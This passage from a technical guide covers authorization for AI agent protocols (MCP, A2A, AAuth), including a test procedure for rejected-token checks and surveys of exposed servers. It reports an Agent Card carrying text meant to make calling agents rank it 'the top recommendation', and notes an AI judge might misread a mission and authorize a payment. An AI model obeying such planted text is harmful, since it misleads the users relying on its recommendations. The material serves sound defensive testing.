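4. The specialist sends this description to the person server, along with the tokens from the first two steps.
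5. The person server checks that the assistant's token was addressed to the specialist. It then decides whether the request fits the work Ana approved, asks her if necessary, and returns a token for the files server.

Under AAuth, the new access can't outlast the assistant's token, but its permissions don't have to be a subset of earlier ones. Hardt gives the example of a flight booking service that has to charge a card through a payment processor. A strict subset rule would block the booking because neither the user nor the first agent could make that charge directly.

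The example shows that permissions at different services are sometimes impossible to compare. It is a less convincing reason to drop the subset rule for Ana's files, because reading and writing mean the same thing at every hop. The booking service could also have its own right to charge cards, separate from what the user delegated. Without the subset rule, the protection depends on the person server's judgement. AAuth can give the server a mission, a plain-language description of the work Ana has approved, and either Ana or another AI system may make the judgement. Unlike a mechanical rule, an AI system could authorize an unexpected payment by misreading the mission.

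Some of Hardt's objections to OAuth are weaker now. Hardt criticises MCP's dynamic registration for giving an agent a different client ID at every server, but metadata documents are replacing dynamic registration. DPoP can also bind OAuth tokens to a key. However, all copies of Ana's assistant still normally share one client ID, so an administrator can't use that ID to block a single compromised copy. WIMSE identifiers might solve this without a new protocol.

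The stronger argument for AAuth is that one server can evaluate every hop, even when the agents belong to different companies. McGuinness argues in *aauth now has a mission layer* that AAuth is a cleaner basis for agents than OAuth, particularly for chains, but adds that independent systems can't be relied on to interpret a mission the same way, and that revoking a mission doesn't guarantee a running agent stops. A person server would also know every service Ana's agents use, which makes it a valuable target.

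The two camps are partly planning for different periods. Hardt presented the first AAuth draft in April as a complement to OAuth, but the September version includes a section on replacing OAuth and API keys. At the June meeting, Hardt reported three deployments and four more on the way. Kasselman distinguished short-term work on existing OAuth systems from replacing infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Ana's company can't wait that long to connect the specialist, and token exchange with an enforced subset rule already meets its needs. It would have more reason to try AAuth if its agents regularly had to work with services that share no authorization server and have no prior agreement with each other.

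## Testing a deployment, and what surveys of live servers found

A system can lack any of these checks and still appear to work. Ana's assistant always sends the right token, so the files server answers her correctly whether or not it checks the token's audience. To find a missing check, a tester has to send requests that the system should reject.

### A test procedure

The tester needs two accounts, here Ana's and Ben's, and a set of harmless files. The first step is to record one normal `read_file` request that succeeds, and to save its headers (without the token) and its body. Each test then changes one thing:

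```bash
call() {
  curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' -X POST https://mcp.example.com/ \
       -H @headers.txt -H "Authorization: Bearer $1" -d @body.json
}
call "$VALID"           # 200
call "$EXPIRED"         # 401
call "$FOR_STORAGE"     # 401
call "$OTHER_ISSUER"    # 401
```

The valid call comes first because a server that refuses everyone would pass all the other tests. `FOR_STORAGE` must be a current token for Ana from the company's own authorization server, with the `files:read` scope and the storage API as its audience. If it has expired, a 401 doesn't show whether the server checks the audience. For `OTHER_ISSUER`, a test authorization server issues a token with Ana's usual claims and the correct audience, but with its own `iss` value and signing key. The expired token should be several minutes past its expiry time, since servers allow for small clock differences.

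The rows on PKCE and reused codes come from the probes that Zhou and colleagues ran against live servers.

| What to send | Correct response | What a wrong response reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_file` with no token | 401 with the address of the resource metadata | Anyone who finds the server can use the tool |
| An expired token | 401 | A stolen token works indefinitely |
| Ana's token for the storage API | 401 | The server doesn't check the audience |
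| A token from another issuer | 401 | An outsider can create tokens in Ana's name |
| `save_file` with only `files:read` | 403 with `insufficient_scope`, and no new file | The consent page promises limits that the server doesn't enforce |
| Ben's token with Ana's state handle or task ID | The same error as for an invented identifier | With a 200, Ben can read Ana's work; with a 403, he learns that it exists |
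| At a proxy, an approved client ID with a changed redirect address | An error page and no redirect | An attacker can receive Ana's authorization code |
| A login without `code_challenge`, then one with the `plain` method | An error both times | A stolen code may be enough to get a token |
| An authorization code for the second time | 400 with `invalid_grant` | An old code from a browser history or log can still produce a token |
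| To an A2A client, an Agent Card with a changed address and the old signature | The client rejects the card and sends no task | The client doesn't verify signatures |

The tester should repeat the first test with `tools/list`, because some operators leave the list of tools public and protect only the calls. If the company uses a gateway, the tester should run every test both through the gateway and directly against the server.

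The redirect test needs several variants. Of the 28 servers that failed it in Zhou and colleagues' study, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as an IP address written as a decimal number or a path that didn't exist. A proxy also needs the two consent tests. One uses a new client in a browser that has an existing consent, and the other moves a login from one browser to another.

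Ben's test should cover cancelling and subscribing as well as reading. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a related fault that needs no identifier, which it calls caller identity confusion. A server stays authorized after one caller's login and then acts for other callers. To test for this, Ana connects her signing account, and then Ben, who hasn't connected his, calls `signature_status`. He should get a request to connect his own account.

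The tester should also try signing the altered Agent Card with a new key and setting `jku` to a site the tester controls, and, in a separate test, deleting the signature. A2A makes signing optional, so a client may accept the unsigned card, but then an attacker can bypass the signature check by removing the signature. A client that knows an agent signs its cards should refuse an unsigned one.

### Finding forwarded tokens in the downstream log

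A correct status code can hide token passthrough. If the files server checks nothing and forwards every token to the storage API, the storage API refuses an expired token, the files server relays the 401, and the test appears to pass. The tester can detect the fault in the storage API's log, which should have no entry for a request that the files server itself refused.

For successful requests, the tester has to compare the tokens that reached the two services. The logs must not contain the tokens themselves, but each service can record a SHA-256 hash of the token it received. If the files server forwards tokens, the hashes (shortened here) match:

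```text
files server  09:20:14  req=71  token=9c41e7  client=https://assistant.example/client.json
storage API   09:20:14  req=71  token=9c41e7  client=https://assistant.example/client.json
```

After a token exchange with delegation, the storage API's entry would look like this:

```text
storage API   09:20:14  req=71  token=2ab08d  client=files-server  actor=files-server
```

Without hashes, the tester can look for requests from the files server's network address that name the assistant as the client or have https://mcp.example.com in the audience. Ana's name doesn't help because it appears in both cases. A missing exchange in the authorization server's log is weak evidence, since the files server may be reusing a token it obtained a few minutes earlier.

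### What the official test tools cover

MCP's maintainers publish a test program, which Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes. To test a client, it starts a server of its own, runs the client against that server and checks the messages. One suite covers authorization:

```bash
npx @modelcontextprotocol/conformance client --command "<client command>" --suite auth
```

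The tests also simulate attacks, according to Carleton, in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, a talk by the maintainer who leads this work.

The framework offers less help with testing servers. In June 2026, the server tests named in its documentation covered connection setup, tools, resources and prompts, but not authorization. *Conformance Coverage* lists a suite for server authorization, but that suite was on a pending branch of a separate copy of the project and followed the November 2025 rules. Running the program with `list --server` shows whether the official version now includes such tests.

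Some rules will probably never have a test, because the Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* lets the people who propose a change exclude any requirement that doesn't show up in protocol messages. Mindgard found that task ownership is one such requirement. A client also can't directly observe token forwarding, which happens between the server and the downstream service.

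A good result for an SDK also doesn't cover code a developer adds, such as the token verifier. The framework accepts a list of expected failures and counts a run as a success when the only tests that fail are on that list, so a customer who receives a passing result from a supplier should ask for the list.

The official test kit for A2A is the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, which is mainly for SDK developers. In April 2026 it still tested version 0.3.0, so a developer should check whether it now covers 1.0. A separate tool, *a2a-compliance*, lets the operator of a deployed agent test it using its address. The tool's documentation cites a report by A2A's maintainers that compliance among real endpoints was "near zero".

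### How many servers are open

On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of 8,774 remote MCP servers (53%) returned their full list of tools to a request without credentials. Aleinikov (2026) published the count on 2 December in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, using data from AllMCPs, a directory that sends live requests to the servers it lists. Servers with an official or owner-verified badge required OAuth more often than community servers (44% vs. 34%).

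Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines for machines on the internet, rather than from a directory. They kept the 7,973 that completed an MCP handshake. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

Other surveys measured different things. TheVibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned* and Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* distinguish servers that list their tools from servers whose tools an anonymous caller can use. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched servers' source code for risky patterns without contacting any servers.

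| Survey | Date | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleinikov | 30 November 2026 | 8,774 remote servers in a directory | 53% list tools without credentials, 34% require OAuth, 6% use API keys |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers from search engines | 40.55% have no authentication, 30.45% use OAuth, 29% use fixed tokens or API keys |
| TheVibeish | December 2025 to February 2026 | 518 servers | 41% have no authentication, and 30% have tools that anyone can call |
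| Wiz | Undated | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% list tools to anonymous callers, and about 42% return real data |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Source code of 14,353 servers in the public registry | About 6.8% have code that exposes them to the network without authentication |
| *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* | March 2026 | 6,137 servers, checked with a purpose-built tool | 46.4% have insecure authorization |

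The May and November samples came from different places, so the rise from 40.55% to 53% isn't evidence of a trend. Earlier counts are mainly of historical interest. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found about 1,000 servers without authorization. TrendAI's undated report *MCP Security* counted 492 with neither client authentication nor encryption.

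#### The 8.5% and 43% figures

Astrix Security's *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, which analysed about 5,200 open-source MCP servers, found that 8.5% used OAuth. Articles about MCP often repeat this figure, along with the claim that 43% of servers have OAuth flaws. In the surveys above, 30% to 34% of remote servers used OAuth in 2026. The 8.5% isn't directly comparable with those results, because a sample of open-source code can include local servers, to which MCP's OAuth rules don't apply.

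The origin of the 43% figure is unconfirmed, and none of the surveys above supports it. It may come from a misreading of research on ordinary login services. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study of OAuth providers published two years before MCP existed, in which testers could weaken or bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. The figure shouldn't go into a risk assessment unless an original study of MCP servers supports it.

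### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested OAuth logins from start to finish. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which the test needed to register clients automatically. The researchers then removed duplicates, broken servers and those behind company access controls, which left 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, and they confirmed 325 flaws in total.

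| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Lets an unknown client register any return address | 114 |
| Accepts a login without PKCE or with the `plain` method | 81 |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts an unregistered client ID | 12 |
| Accepts an authorization code twice | 6 |

The results may not apply to every MCP server with OAuth. The 119 servers are 5% of those with OAuth, and all of them support dynamic registration, where the most common flaw occurs. The sample also excludes 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected.

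How serious the most common flaw is depends on the rest of the login. A hostile return address does less harm if Ana sees it on a consent page before she agrees, but 72 servers didn't show it. The PKCE result is harder to excuse, because PKCE is a basic part of MCP's login procedure and the server can enforce it alone.

### What the counts cannot show

A server may be open on purpose, since a company that publishes product documentation through MCP has no reason to require a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The 40.55% includes both servers left open on purpose and those exposed by mistake.

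A login requirement doesn't show that the developers were careful either. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, a platform that puts its own login service in front of every server, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere were open. From outside, a login the platform adds by default looks the same as one the developer chose, and the servers behind the platform's login could still have no checks of their own.

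Missing audience checks are harder to count. To find one, a scanner needs a valid token that the same authorization server issued for a different service, and an outsider rarely has such a token. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine types of flaw, none of which concerns the audience. Bug reports don't reveal missing checks either, because users complain when a server refuses them, not when it accepts a token it should reject. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a representative case of faulty token validation in which a server failed to process requests because a claim didn't match.

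Kraishan's source-code scanner flagged 98 of the 14,353 servers (0.68%) for forwarding a caller's credential in an outgoing `Authorization` header. After checking a sample of the warnings by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to 0.54%. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add cases that the scanner missed. Two of 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing did forward tokens, so the true share could be several times higher. The share may be higher still among servers that could make this mistake, because many of the servers may have no incoming token to forward.

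Automated security scores vary too much to establish how risky MCP servers are. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners label 96.89% of MCP servers as risky and concluded that these warnings are unreliable. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, runs another scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Kraishan's manual checks of one scanner's warnings help explain such gaps. About four in five warnings about forwarded tokens were correct, but only one in six warnings about command injection were.

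Several of the surveys also come from companies that sell protection against the problems they count, including Wiz, Bitsight and TrendAI. Their numbers may be accurate, but these companies have a reason to lead with the most alarming one. In Wiz's report, the share of exposed servers that returned data (42%) deserves more weight than the share that listed their tools (70%).

Any result also goes out of date quickly. Kraishan found 370 servers in the public registry that had kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but a company that had tested such a server before the move would have to test it again.

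### Which revision servers follow

The surveys disagree about which protocol version most servers use. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, of which 89.4% used the version of 26 March 2025. Censys called this the latest stable version, although two newer ones had appeared by then. According to Wiz, nearly all exposed servers still negotiate the original November 2024 version, which had no authorization rules.

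The scanners may have caused the difference. In the handshake that these revisions use, the client proposes a version, and a server that supports it replies with the same one. A scanner that proposes an old version can therefore make a newer server look old. If Censys and Wiz proposed different versions, both could have reported their results correctly.

Neither survey counts servers that follow the July 2026 revision, and its adoption is unknown. A server's version number shows only which message format it accepts. A server on the March 2025 revision may check token audiences more carefully than one on the newest revision, which may still have the TypeScript SDK's audience check switched off.

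### Measurements of A2A agents

Public A2A agents are still rare. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two reviewers read the cards for text that could manipulate a calling agent. They judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, included an instruction to make Einstein "the top recommendation". The study doesn't report how many agents required authentication or signed their cards.

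*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a July 2026 probe of 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of APIs. The probe found 65 agent cards, and only 10 passed every structural check for A2A version 1.0. That number is probably too low, because Lane counts the field name `supportedInterfaces` as an error when it is the correct name in 1.0. The checks therefore seem to mix two versions of the protocol. Two other findings don't depend on these checks. Fifteen cards were at the old address, where a client for the current version won't look. Some cards pointed to MCP servers, so a published card doesn't prove that an agent uses A2A.

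Neither study tested agents with expired tokens or tokens meant for another service. Both covered only public addresses, so they missed agents that companies run on internal networks.
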